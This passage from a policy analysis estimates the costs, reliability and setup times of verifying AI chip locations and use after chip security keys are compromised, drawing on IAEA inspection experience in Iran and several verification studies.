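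A compromise also makes inspections less efficient. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes on-site inspections as effective but labor-intensive, and suggests using location checks first and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. If the location checks can't be trusted, inspectors have to choose sites at random or rely on other leads. Video inspections would reduce travel, but the same paper warns that an operator could stage them or generate the footage with AI.

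### What nuclear inspections cost

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offers a rough comparison because it regularly sends inspectors to civilian sites in many countries. In recent years it has spent roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards, which check that states don't divert nuclear material. Its inspectors have made about 3,000 field visits a year, taking around 14,000 inspector-days including travel. That works out to about €50,000 per visit, or €11,000 per inspector-day.

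These averages include much more than wages, because the budget also pays for laboratories, cameras, satellite images and the analysts who judge whether a country's reports are consistent. A chip inspectorate would need similar analysts to calculate chip balances, but it wouldn't need to analyze uranium samples.

At €50,000 per visit, 1,200 visits a year would cost €60 million. But the average nuclear visit takes fewer than five inspector-days, while a visit to check 150 chips would take about 34 at Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year. Based on the cost per inspector-day, the total would be about €450 million a year. The second estimate is more than seven times the first because it assumes longer visits, and we can't work out from nuclear inspections how long it takes to check a chip.

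### A budget for 300 sites

Suppose each of the 300 sites holds 50,000 chips, for a total of 15 million. In the low case, inspectors check 150 chips per visit, enough for a 95 percent chance of detecting that 1,000 are missing from one site. The chance is about the same if the 1,000 are missing from many sites, since inspectors check 0.3 percent of the chips at every site. In the high case, they check 1,480 chips per visit, enough for the same chance of detecting that 100 are missing from one site.

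The pay in the table is CBO's average for federal employees, and the number of inspectors follows from Shavit's rate. The other assumptions are invented.

| Item | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors needed | 180 | 1,776 |
| Inspectors' pay | $43 million | $426 million |
| Support staff | $22 million (one for every two inspectors) | $426 million (one for each inspector) |
| Travel and training | $9 million ($50,000 per inspector) | $178 million ($100,000 per inspector) |
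| Meters, cameras and seals | $60 million ($200,000 per site) | $600 million ($2 million per site) |
| Day-and-night staff at the gates | None | $720 million (ten people per site) |
| Total per year | $134 million | $2.35 billion |

Neither case includes the cost of searching for undeclared sites, or of network taps and recomputation. Taps and recomputation are hard to price because nobody has built a complete system.

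The cost depends heavily on how many chips each inspector can check. Shavit wrote "at least" 1,000 a year, or four or five per working day. That seems slow for a test that lasts seconds, but opening servers and recording the chips' identities would take most of the time. If an inspector could check 20 chips a day, the high total would fall by about $800 million.

For the US government alone, the program would be a large commitment. The Trump administration requested $450 million for all of BIS in fiscal year 2027, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods*. The low case would take 30 percent of that, and the high case would cost five times as much.

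The program looks much cheaper when compared with the value of the chips. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, values 1,700 H100-class chips at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*, from Financial Express, relays an estimate of about $70,000 for each newer Blackwell chip, based on a report that 36,000 of them installed in Malaysia would cost more than $2.5 billion. At these prices, the 15 million chips are worth between $375 billion and $1.05 trillion. Each year, the program would cost 0.01 to 0.04 percent of that value in the low case and 0.2 to 0.6 percent in the high case.

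Only part of this cost results from the compromise, because a verifying body would send some inspectors anyway. If working location checks let it make a tenth as many visits, losing those checks would raise staff and travel spending in the low case from about $7 million to $74 million a year.

The cost would probably grow quickly. Total AI computing capacity has increased about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. If the smallest violation that matters stays at 1,000 H100e, the number of checks has to grow at the same rate. Faster chips wouldn't reduce that number, because a cheater would need fewer of them to reach 1,000 H100e. After two years of this growth, the low case would need nearly 2,000 inspectors instead of 180.

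### Lost computing time

Opening a server stops all eight of its chips, so a sample of 150 chips from 150 servers takes 1,200 chips out of use. If each server is down for four hours, the operator loses 4,800 chip-hours. A chip that costs $70,000 and lasts four years costs about $2 per hour, so the loss is about $9,600 per visit, or $11.5 million a year across the program.

The high case is much more disruptive. A sample of 1,480 chips could be spread across nearly a quarter of the site's 6,250 servers. If each of those servers is down for a day, and the operator could have rented out the lost chip-hours at $4 each, a visit costs $1.1 million and the program costs operators about $1.4 billion a year. The downtime is still only about 0.26 percent of the sites' computing time.

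Calibrating the power meters adds to these losses. If all 50,000 chips run a known task for an hour, the operator loses $100,000 of computing at $2 per chip-hour. Doing this once a year at every site would cost operators $30 million, more than the chip tests cost in the low case.

Interruptions to a training run could cost more than either. If removing one server halts a run on 50,000 chips for ten minutes, the operator loses over 8,000 chip-hours. Removing 150 servers one at a time, with a halt for each, would cost about $2.5 million per visit. Inspectors can avoid most of this cost by choosing the servers on arrival and watching them until the run next stops on its own. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, a run on 50,000 chips would stop about once an hour.

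With calibration, operators would lose about $40 million a year in the low case and $1.4 billion in the high case. Adding the verifying body's costs brings the high-case total to $3.8 billion, about 1 percent of the chips' value at the lower price.

### Secrets and wrongful suspicion

Exposed secrets have no market price, but even a small risk of exposing a valuable one can be expensive. Suppose stolen model weights would cost a developer $1 billion, and each visit carries a one in 10,000 chance of such a theft (both numbers are invented). The expected loss would be $100,000 per visit, or $120 million a year, nearly as much as the verifying body's whole budget in the low case. Spending to reduce that risk would therefore make sense, for instance on separate test equipment and on staff to clear the servers before each visit.

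In the design described in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, confidential data never leaves the site, even encrypted, so someone has to install and guard the computers that do the checking at every site.

Inspections put secrets at risk, and R Street Institute argues that location checks could too, because they would add a network connection to the isolated part of the chip that protects data and keys. The fallback doesn't need that connection, but it brings more people into the building.

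If the test wrongly fails 1 percent of genuine chips, it will produce 1,800 false alarms a year in the low case and nearly 18,000 in the high case. Repeating each failed test would reduce these to about 18 and 180 if the errors are random, and investigating that many should be affordable.

The greater cost comes from actions taken before an investigation ends. Suppose a false alarm leads a supplier to hold back 5,000 chips for 60 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the buyer loses $14.4 million worth of computing, enough to pay for more than 100 visits in the low case. The verifying body should therefore set a deadline for resolving alarms, and perhaps create a fund to compensate operators it has wrongly accused.

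The essay *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement between rival states would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every technical bug as a deliberate violation. It cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as an example of escalation based on ambiguous evidence. It proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical, and agreeing on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that ends with a finding of either error or malice.

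### Who pays, and what it does to small operators

Companies already bear some of the cost of verification through Nvidia's site visits and the monitoring tool it is imposing on foreign cloud providers. Nvidia has not said when it will start requiring the tool, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

Industry groups objected that the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements were "burdensome", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Infobae reports that Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could comply. Nvidia has not confirmed this. Transformer adds that Nvidia's concern is losing the trust of foreign customers, a loss that an inspection budget would not include.

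*Near-Term Verification Methods* suggests that independent auditors accredited by BIS could do some of the checking, so the agency would not have to hire hundreds of inspectors. No accreditation system for these auditors exists yet. An auditor whom the operator chooses and pays has an incentive to overlook violations, so the verifying body should assign the auditors even if operators pay their fees.

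Charging each operator for its own inspections would cost small operators the most per chip, because a small site needs nearly as many checks as a large one. Inspectors need about 129 checks to have a 95 percent chance of catching a 2 percent gap at a site with 500 chips, compared with 150 at a site with 50,000. Inspectors' pay alone for four visits a year would cost about $3 per chip at the large site and $250 per chip at the small one, which is 1 percent of the purchase price of a $25,000 chip every year.

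A flat annual fee per chip would spread the cost more evenly. The fee would have to be about $9 in the low case and $157 in the high case to cover the verifying body's budget. The body could also reduce its work by defining a violation as a total number of chips across all small sites, such as 1,000, and visiting a random selection of those sites each year. Most small operators would then go years without a visit. An operator that cheats could hope to be one of them, so the selection would have to stay secret until the inspectors arrived.

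Inspecting small sites could cost even less if chips' physical fingerprints prove reliable, because the verifying body could then check chips remotely without trusting their keys. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* uses eight 2.9-second runs per seed. At that rate, recording 20 seeds per chip would take about eight minutes and allow two checks a year for ten years. At $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about 26 cents per chip, or about $4 million for all 15 million chips. The verifying body has to make the recordings while it still knows which chip it is measuring, so most of the saving depends on making them before anyone steals a key.

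## How much assurance do the methods give together?

A verifying body with inspectors, meters and satellite images will use them together, because each misses things that another may catch. Several mediocre methods can together give good assurance if they fail for different reasons, but the extra methods add very little if one forged document or one uncooperative government can defeat them all.

Together, the methods give fairly good assurance against a cloud company in a country that cooperates with inspectors, but much less against a state hiding a data center on its own territory.

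### When three searches find nothing

Suppose investigators put the chance that a country has a hidden cluster of AI chips at 20 percent. They search satellite images, check purchase records and invite whistleblowers to come forward, and find nothing. If the cluster exists, the satellite search has a 50 percent chance of missing it, the records check has a 50 percent chance and the call for whistleblowers has a 70 percent chance. These numbers are illustrative.

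If the misses are independent, all three methods miss an existing cluster with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.175. By Bayes' rule, the chance that there is a cluster after all is

0.2 × 0.175 / (0.2 × 0.175 + 0.8) ≈ 0.042

The 0.8 is the chance that there was never a cluster, in which case the searches would find nothing, barring false alarms. Finding nothing in all three searches lowers the chance that a cluster exists from 20 percent to about 4 percent.

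Suppose the methods fail together, so that whatever hides the cluster from the satellites also hides it from the other two. All three then miss it with probability 0.5, and the remaining chance is 0.1/0.9, or about 11 percent, the same figure the investigators would have reached with the satellite images alone.

Real cases probably lie in between. The middle row of the table assumes that a single cause defeats all three methods in 30 percent of cases where a cluster exists, and that the methods otherwise fail independently. Each method's miss rate stays the same.

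| How the methods fail | Chance that all three miss a cluster | Remaining chance of a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 17.5% | 4% |
| Through a common cause in 30% of cases | 33% | 8% |
| Always together | 50% | 11% |

In the middle case, adding more methods with the same weakness would hardly help. The common cause would defeat them all, so even a hundred couldn't bring the remaining chance below 7 percent. Adding one method that the common cause doesn't affect would bring it down to 4 percent, even if that method missed half of all clusters.

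The result also depends on how suspicious the investigators were at the start. A rival government that initially put the chance of a cluster at 50 percent would still put it at 15 percent after three independent searches found nothing, compared with 4 percent for the investigators who began at 20 percent. This is a good reason to state assurance as a probability of detection, here 82.5 percent for independent methods, which two governments can agree on even if they don't trust the country equally.

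### What makes methods fail together

A false shipping record can defeat several checks at once. A chip balance, a register and an export audit may all take the number of chips from the same packing list. If the list shows 5,000 chips but the crates held 6,000, every check that relies on it will give 5,000. At least one count should therefore be made without the list, for example by the packaging plant or by an inspector who opens the crates.

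An insider can do similar damage. A site manager might escort the inspectors, keep the repair log and answer the interviewers' questions. If the manager is lying, the log and the interview will agree, and the inspectors may take this as confirmation.

The host government is probably the most important common cause of failure, since it can stop inspections, interviews and meter readings on the same day. The verifying body would then have only satellite images, foreign trade records and intelligence. But the refusal is visible to everyone, so the body shouldn't treat a blocked inspection as one that found nothing. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear inspection practice a refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of violation, and that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation. If governments hiding a cluster are three times as likely to refuse as those that aren't (an invented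 ratio), a refusal raises the chance of a hidden cluster from 20 to 43 percent.

Sometimes the connection between methods helps the verifying body, because hiding from one method can expose a violator to another. For example, a data center on the seabed is harder to see from space, but someone who helped to build it might reveal it. In such cases, the methods together can be more likely to catch a violator than a calculation that treats them as independent suggests.

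### A violator chooses the weakest check

Multiplying miss probabilities makes sense only for methods that look for the same violation. An agreement can be broken in several ways, and a violator needs only one of them. Baker and colleagues divide the work of verification into four tasks:

- confirm that the declared work is what the chips really ran
- confirm that this work follows the rules
- confirm that known data centers do no undeclared work
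- confirm that there are no hidden clusters

Suppose the verifying body would detect three kinds of violation with probabilities of 95, 90 and 80 percent, and a hidden cluster with a probability of 50 percent (invented figures). A violator who knows this will build a hidden cluster, so the agreement as a whole has a detection probability of about 50 percent. Spending money to raise the 95 percent to 99 would not change that. As the computing power needed for a violation shrinks, hidden sites are likely to be the hardest violation to detect, so extra spending on declared sites may soon stop improving the overall result.

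This rule of thumb has exceptions. The weakest route may be too expensive or too slow for the violator. A violator may also combine small violations, for instance by running 500 chips at a secret site and hiding the work of another 500 at a declared one. If the checks for each kind of violation detect only those involving 1,000 chips or more, they will miss both. Baker and colleagues suggest setting lower limits for the separate tasks, such as half the overall limit.

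### Six layers, and what they take from the chip

Baker and colleagues propose six *layers* of verification, each a set of similar methods that together cover all four tasks. They claim that any one layer, fully implemented, could verify compliance alone. The proposal concerns the use of thousands of AI chips over several months, so they don't promise that it would catch small projects. The last column of the table is partly inferred.

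| Layer | How it would work | What it may still need from the AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | The chips keep signed records of what they run | Everything |
| Network taps | Separate devices record the data that chips exchange | Traffic that the verifier can read |
| Analog sensors | Sensors estimate the total work, and trusted computers rerun samples of the declared work | A chip of the same type for the reruns |
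| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Very little |
| Interviews | Verifiers question staff and look for inconsistencies | Very little |
| National intelligence | States use human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | Very little |

Making each layer work on its own is still a research goal. Baker and colleagues drew on the literature and 18 expert interviews and found plausible answers to every way of cheating they had identified, but nobody has yet built the complete layers and attacked them. Taps and sensors can't find hidden clusters, so one of these two layers also tracks chips from the factory onward, and the other also uses tamper-proof servers that won't run forbidden work.

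Without the on-chip layer, five layers remain in principle, but the verifying body loses precision. On-chip features could leave the smallest margin of error because they show a chip's code and data directly. From outside, the body has to infer what a chip is doing. Baker and colleagues therefore think off-chip methods suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. Once the on-chip controls are broken, the body could rule out only larger violations than before.

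Some of the remaining layers also rely on the chips more than they appear to. A network tap is useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the verifier has the key. Chips with confidential computing features, which keep data hidden from anyone outside the chip, may encrypt what they send. For the tap to work, the operator would have to turn that encryption off in normal use or hand over the keys inside a computer that the operator supervises.

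If the verifier reruns declared work on the same type of chip, a hidden flaw in that chip could make a false result look right. The verifier can instead convert the program to run on its own hardware, and compare the chip's power use with what a model of the chip predicts. The verifier could also imitate the chip in software, but one of the experts interviewed estimated that this would take around 10,000 times as much computing, so it would work only for tiny samples.

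Tracking chips from the factory onward can fail in the same way. Baker and colleagues suggest hard-to-forge identifiers, but if the identifier is a key inside the chip, a stolen root key makes it unreliable. Tracking would then depend on serial numbers, seals, repeated counts and perhaps physical fingerprints.

The three layers based on people don't have this weakness, but they all depend on how many people know about the violation. The published contributor lists name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and they probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centers. A secret project could use fewer people, and AI systems that write code and do research will probably reduce the number further. The fear that keeps whistleblowers silent would also make interviews unreliable, but intercepted signals and hacking don't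 need a willing witness, so the three layers together probably give about as much assurance as two independent ones.

### The Oxford report's pessimistic assumptions

A larger study reached a cautiously optimistic answer after assuming that verification would be difficult. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, made four assumptions:

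- developers can train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency
- better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of computing can do
- militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work
- future treaties may need to apply detailed rules even to that secret work

The report finds that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative new technology. They can already verify agreements to pool resources for a shared project. They cannot yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but the report predicts that they would be able to after five years of serious effort. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would still be hard to verify, because states would be reluctant to let rivals examine the weapons.

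The positive answer for data centers depends on rival states building and guarding a neutral data center together, where computers could check secret data without showing it to either side. The states would also have to inspect the hardware in every relevant data center and then monitor it continuously, with security good enough to resist very capable attackers. Installing all this would take political will, and without it the report predicts that AI computations will remain largely unverifiable.

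These conditions are harder to meet when the chips are compromised. Harack and colleagues describe two ways to give the neutral data center trustworthy records. One uses the confidential computing features already present in leading chips, so it could be started quickly. The other adds new verification hardware to the network, where it commits to a record of all traffic. They suggest running both, because the two methods rest on different roots of trust. If someone steals the chips' root key, only the network version remains trustworthy, and they say many questions about its difficulty, cost and timing are still open. They estimate that developers could design, build and deploy some off-chip devices within several months.

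The Oxford report is also less confident than Baker and colleagues about evidence from people. It considers such evidence too unreliable to be one of an agreement's main supports, although it can be collected quickly and is useful alongside other methods. The Oxford view seems safer when the violator is a state, while Baker and colleagues' view is more plausible when the violator is a company in a country that protects whistleblowers.

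Where the two studies agree, their conclusions aren't fully independent, because Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, is an author of both. Aaron Scher of MIRI also worked on the Oxford report and on MIRI's draft treaty.

### Switching off what nobody can verify

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says what would happen if all these methods together were not good enough. States would first bring all but the smallest clusters of chips into declared facilities, and a technical body would then check how the chips are used. If the body can't get sufficient assurance that they aren't doing forbidden work, "AI hardware must be powered off, and its non-operation continually verified". On-site inspectors would do this, or the body could approve another method.

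The best argument for the rule is that confirming a chip is off is much easier than finding out what it is computing. The site with 50,000 H100s described earlier draws 65 megawatts at full load. If 100 of those chips are doing forbidden work, they account for about 130 kilowatts, or 0.2 percent of the total, which is far too little to notice. With every chip off, the lights and cameras might draw 50 kilowatts (an invented figure), and turning on 100 chips would more than triple the reading. Inspectors also don't need to see any code or data, so the operator's secrets are safer.

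The rule also means nobody has to prove a violation. After a key theft, the verifying body could say it no longer knows what the chips are doing, without accusing anyone. Operators who want their chips back on would have a strong reason to accept meters and inspectors.

Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as reliable even in the worst case, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. The switch has to be physical. The draft lists remote deactivation through the chip as a possible control, but altered firmware could ignore the command, and a thief with the right key might be able to send it to someone else's chips. Inspectors would also have to keep counting the chips, since an owner can carry away a switched-off chip.

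At the $2 per chip-hour used above, a month without power at this site would waste $72 million worth of computing. If a stolen root key affected all 15 million chips in the example budget, a month-long shutdown would cost about $21.6 billion, roughly nine times the high estimate for a year of inspections (calculated here). These figures exclude losses to the businesses that use the chips. A sensible body would therefore prepare inspections for the most important sites in advance, so that it could let them keep running. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that reliable checks on chip activity would also make states more willing to join an agreement, because shutdowns would be unnecessary.

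The politics may be even harder. The draft agreement gives the United States and China each a veto over the technical body's decisions, so either could presumably block a shutdown of its own chips. According to the proposal, there is no political will for such an agreement today, and militaries and intelligence agencies would probably resist monitoring. The proposal would let sensitive sites rely more on automated checks, with less access for foreign inspectors. This would be a problem if the chips' controls were broken, because the most sensitive sites would have the fewest inspectors to gather evidence in place of the chips' own.

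A rival could also abuse the rule by claiming doubts it doesn't have. The article leaves room for this because it gives no number for "sufficient" assurance. The parties could agree in advance on a threshold, for example that chips may run if the remaining methods have a 90 percent chance of detecting, within six months, forbidden work on 1,000 chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with ambiguous evidence first request clarification and conduct focused investigations, and leave temporary shutdowns for later. That order seems right for a strange meter reading at one site, but it may be too slow after the theft of a root key, since a violator could be doing forbidden work in the meantime.

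Chips that are switched off also stay with their owners, so a state that leaves the agreement can turn them on again at once. If states had dismantled both the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, according to the draft. The draft keeps the chips because existing AI services are useful and because better verification could later let idle chips run safely. The rule has no effect on chips at undiscovered sites.

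### What each violator could still hide

The table rates what the fallback can do against three kinds of violator. "Restored" means it can probably answer the question for any violation large enough to matter. "Partly restored" means it would catch only some of these violations, and "lost" means it gives no dependable answer. The ratings are judgments based on the evidence above. They assume that the cloud company's host government cooperates, and that the state has signed an agreement allowing inspections of its declared sites.

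| Question | Smuggling ring | Cloud company | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the chips there? | **Restored.** Dummy servers fail when an inspector switches on a random sample. | **Restored.** About 150 checks at a site with 50,000 chips have a 95 percent chance of exposing a gap of 1,000. | **Restored** at the sites it opens. Inspectors count chips in closed rooms as missing. |
| Are any missing? | **Partly restored.** Trade records reveal large gaps, but rings forge papers, and perhaps a quarter of smuggling comes to light. | **Partly restored.** Outside records can show that thousands are missing. A shared register of serial numbers would do better, but none exists yet. | **Partly restored.** Foreign sellers can confirm imports, but the state can falsify its own production and scrap figures. |
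| What are they doing? | **Lost.** Nobody can put a meter or tap on chips that have disappeared. | **Partly restored.** Meters, contracts and staff give useful evidence, but recomputation isn't ready for large sites. | **Lost** for now, unless the chips are off. A capable state could probably get around today's sensors and taps. |
| Is there a hidden site? | **Partly restored.** Informants and purchase records may lead to one, but a small site looks like any other building. | **Partly restored.** Landlords, utilities and employees can reveal a large site, and the company can't silence them all. A small one may escape. | **Lost** for all but the largest sites. The state controls the electricity records and can intimidate witnesses, and a search might miss 10,000 H100e or more. |

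## How soon must the fallback begin, and how long does it last?

The ratings above assume that the verifying body already has inspectors, meters and records. If it starts assembling them only after learning of a compromise, the violator may have had months to move chips, and some evidence may be permanently lost. The fallback also weakens over time, because better chips and algorithms let a violator do more in an undetected building.

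### From the theft to the first count

Suppose someone steals a root key and the regulator finds out six months later. Hiring and training inspectors takes three more months (both delays are invented). The 180 inspectors in the low-cost budget then need three months to visit all 300 sites once. That first round ends a year after the theft, and in that year 1,000 H100s at a hidden site could complete about 12 training runs of 10²⁴ operations, each at the draft treaty's limit.

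The first round can only test a sample, because testing all 15 million chips would take the same inspectors about 83 years. Inspectors have to compare the sample with a list, and an operator who writes the list after the theft can leave out the missing chips.

Discovering that a key has been copied could easily be the longest delay, since replies signed with the copy look genuine. Inspectors could expose the theft by finding an empty slot whose chip answered a location check that morning, so it makes sense to visit a few sites at random before anyone suspects anything. Suppose the body visits 30 of the 300 sites each year and makes 150 checks at each, and a tenth of the sites are each missing 1,000 of their 50,000 chips. It then has about a 95 percent chance of finding an empty slot within a year, using four or five inspectors. If only one site is cheating, the chance is about 10 percent,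 so a program this small would probably miss a local compromise.

### What the IAEA lost in Iran

The IAEA has lost continuity of knowledge in Iran twice, first about equipment and later about uranium. Inspectors might still be able to restore it for the uranium.

The IAEA's ordinary safeguards track nuclear material. Iran's 2015 agreement with world powers (the JCPOA) gave the agency more to monitor, including the production of centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and of their rotors and bellows. Iran halted this extra monitoring in 2021, according to Iran International. Inspectors last verified Iran's heavy water plant in February 2021, according to a May 2025 report by the IAEA (2025).

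In June 2022, Iran began removing 27 surveillance cameras from its nuclear sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022). About 40 others stayed in the country, according to Dawn's *Iran's removal of cameras may deal 'fatal blow' to nuclear talks*, but they couldn't make up for the loss. The Iran Primer's *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"* reports that the removed cameras had covered centrifuge production, uranium mines and storage. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, warned that Iran could now build centrifuges and move them to unknown places. He said monitoring had to resume within three to four weeks (World Nuclear News, *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*), but it did not.

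Ordinary inspections continued almost daily until Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. The IAEA then stopped all field inspections for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement. After the fighting, Iran let inspectors back into undamaged facilities but not the bombed ones. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, an Associated Press report from November 2025, lists the Bushehr power plant, the Tehran Research Reactor and three other facilities in Tehran among the undamaged facilities inspectors returned to. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says its unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reports that inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once by February 2026.

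A new war began on 28 February 2026, and inspectors' access shrank again. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors visited Bushehr that September but had no access to other facilities. In November, they still could not locate 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material.

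The Institute for Science and International Security (2025), a Washington research group, quotes the agency as saying that the gap in its knowledge of uranium "urgently needs to be addressed", but that it "will not be able to restore" its knowledge of centrifuges, their parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate.

The likely reason is that inspectors had measured the uranium before they lost sight of it. If Iran gives them access, they can weigh what is there and compare it with a known total. They have no such total for centrifuges, because Iran made them for years without inspectors watching, so counting every centrifuge Iran shows them would not tell them how many it had made.

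Chips could present either problem. If inspectors or an outside manufacturer recorded 50,000 chips before a compromise, inspectors can compare a later count with that record. Most Nvidia chips would have such a record, at least of the number made, because packaging plants and assemblers outside the buyer's country keep production records. Chips that a state makes for itself are more like the centrifuges, because if nobody monitors the factory while it is running, later inspections of data centers can't establish how many chips it made.

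A declaration is also a poor substitute for a first visit. In 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. More than a year later, the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. A register of data centers that nobody has visited would leave similar gaps.

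The comparison has limits, because war and politics shut the inspectors out of Iran, while a key theft wouldn't by itself end inspectors' access. A verifying body that still had access could begin recounting at once. But like the IAEA, it would have trouble accounting for anything moved or manufactured while it wasn't watching.

Before a break, the body needs at least the factory serial numbers, the shipping records, and one physical count at each large site. Photographs, seals and physical fingerprints would help it recognize individual chips later.

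The fallback also needs a deadline for each check. The IAEA's timeliness goals set how often inspectors should verify each kind of material, and by November 2025 its check of Iran's highly enriched uranium was overdue. For chips, a sensible interval would depend on how long a violation takes. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 29 days on 1,000 H100s, so someone could remove the chips after one quarterly visit, finish two or three runs and return them before the next. Cameras and seals would have to cover the time between visits.

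### What can begin in weeks, months and years

Grossi's window of three to four weeks is shorter than almost every published estimate of how long verification takes to set up. The table draws mainly on the most detailed estimates, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which rates dozens of methods by the time needed to design and implement them. That study groups all the quick methods as "under a year", so the table's division between weeks and months is a judgment.

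| Earliest useful start | Method | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks | Collect sales, shipping and payment records | Under a year |
| Weeks | Visit the largest known sites and count chips | Under a year |
| Weeks | Open whistleblower channels and interview staff | Little preparation |
| Months | Register all chips and their owners | Under a year |
| Months | Put meters on power feeds | None, but meters are on sale |
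| Months | Slow the links between groups of servers | About a year |
| One to two years | Watch data center gates jointly | Under two years |
| One to three years | Attach off-chip sensors to servers | One to three years |
| One to five years | Rerun samples of declared work | One to five years |
| Two to five years | Seal chips in FlexHEG enclosures | Two to five years |
| Two years or more | Replace chips with more secure ones | At least two years |

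The methods at the top can start quickly because they use things that already exist. Sellers have their invoices, and an inspector with legal access and a list can open a server right away. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programs and interviews to provide some assurance with little preparation. If a government passed the necessary laws, trained inspectors and agreed on test software before any compromise, the first visits could take place within weeks of one.

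Cutting the fast links between server racks is probably the quickest way to limit what chips can do together without switching them off. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* rates this as achievable with a year of lead time. Technicians would replace cables that carry about 400 gigabytes a second with ordinary connections that carry perhaps 100 megabytes a second, 4,000 times less. The essay also estimates that verifiers could probably rerun samples of declared work within a year, while *Mechanisms* estimates one to five years. The longer estimate seems safer for a treaty between rivals because, according to *Mechanisms*, rivals would probably need a jointly trusted data center for these reruns, which could take up to six years.

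Manufacturing could delay the sensors. When it appeared, *Mechanisms* put the number of high-performance AI chips in the world in the low millions and said that making enough sensors might take many months or a couple of years. The more recent count of 20.2 million chips would require about 2.5 million sensors, even if each sensor could cover a server with eight chips. Harack and colleagues think a few years of intense work could let states verify rules about data center computation at scale. Even if some off-chip devices take several months, as they estimate, full coverage could take much longer.

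All the estimates in *Mechanisms* assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and *Mechanisms* reports low confidence in most of them. They also count from the day work starts. A government that waits until a key is stolen to fund sensors will probably have to rely on inspectors, records and power meters for at least a year.

The study recommends starting early for this reason. It called for governments to begin tracking H100 resales during 2025 and for large cloud companies to report where their AI data centers are. It also advises against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities, which inspectors would have great difficulty entering.

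### What fits below 10 megawatts

Once the fallback is running, technical progress weakens it. A satellite search can miss data centers below about 10 megawatts. That limit depends on cooling equipment and stays the same as chips improve, but a data center below it can do more and more computing.

*Mechanisms* gives an improvement in computing per watt of about 1.6 times a year, or about 4.1 times (1.6³) over three years. A 10-megawatt site that holds 10,000 H100e today could then hold about 41,000, enough to complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in seven days instead of 29.

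Algorithms improve too, so developers need less computing to train a model of a given ability. *Mechanisms* uses an estimate of about three times less each year. If computing per watt improves by a factor *h* each year and algorithms by a factor *a*, the usefulness of a site with fixed power grows after *t* years by

*G* = (*ha*)^*t*

If *h* is 1.6 and *a* is 3, a 10-megawatt site becomes 4.8², or about 23, times as useful in two years. A violator could instead shrink the site and keep the same ability, so a project that needs 10 megawatts today would need only about 430 kilowatts after two years. Even a data center more than twice that size looks much like a hospital or a supermarket from above.

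The answer depends heavily on algorithmic progress, which is hard to measure. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of language models released between 2012 and 2023. It found that the computing needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. Over a year, that interval means the computing needed falls by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3. The table also includes a case with no algorithmic progress and an invented tenfold case, the latter because *Mechanisms* warns that progress could speed up if AI systems automate AI research.

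| Algorithmic improvement per year | Usefulness of a 10 MW site after two years | Time until a 10 MW project fits in 1 MW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 times | 4.9 years |
| 1.8 times | 8 times | 2.2 years |
| 3 times | 23 times | 18 months |
| 5.3 times | 72 times | 13 months |
| 10 times (invented) | 256 times | 10 months |

Even at the slow end of the interval, a project that a satellite search could have found will, after only about two years, fit into a building that the search probably can't identify.

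This calculation overstates the problem posed by some violators. Hardware progress helps only owners who can get new chips. Someone who has only old H100s benefits just from better algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold each year, those chips become 9 times as useful after two years, rather than 23 times. A 10-megawatt project would then take 25 months to shrink to one megawatt, rather than 18. Export controls and tracking chips from the factory can therefore slow the rate at which satellite searches become less effective, even if they do nothing about chips already hidden.

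It understates the problem for an owner with several buildings. *Mechanisms* considers 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each, working together as one cluster of 100,000. Each data center would draw about six megawatts, about as much as 5,500 American homes, which is already below the limit. According to the study, a state could probably accept the loss of efficiency from splitting the work.

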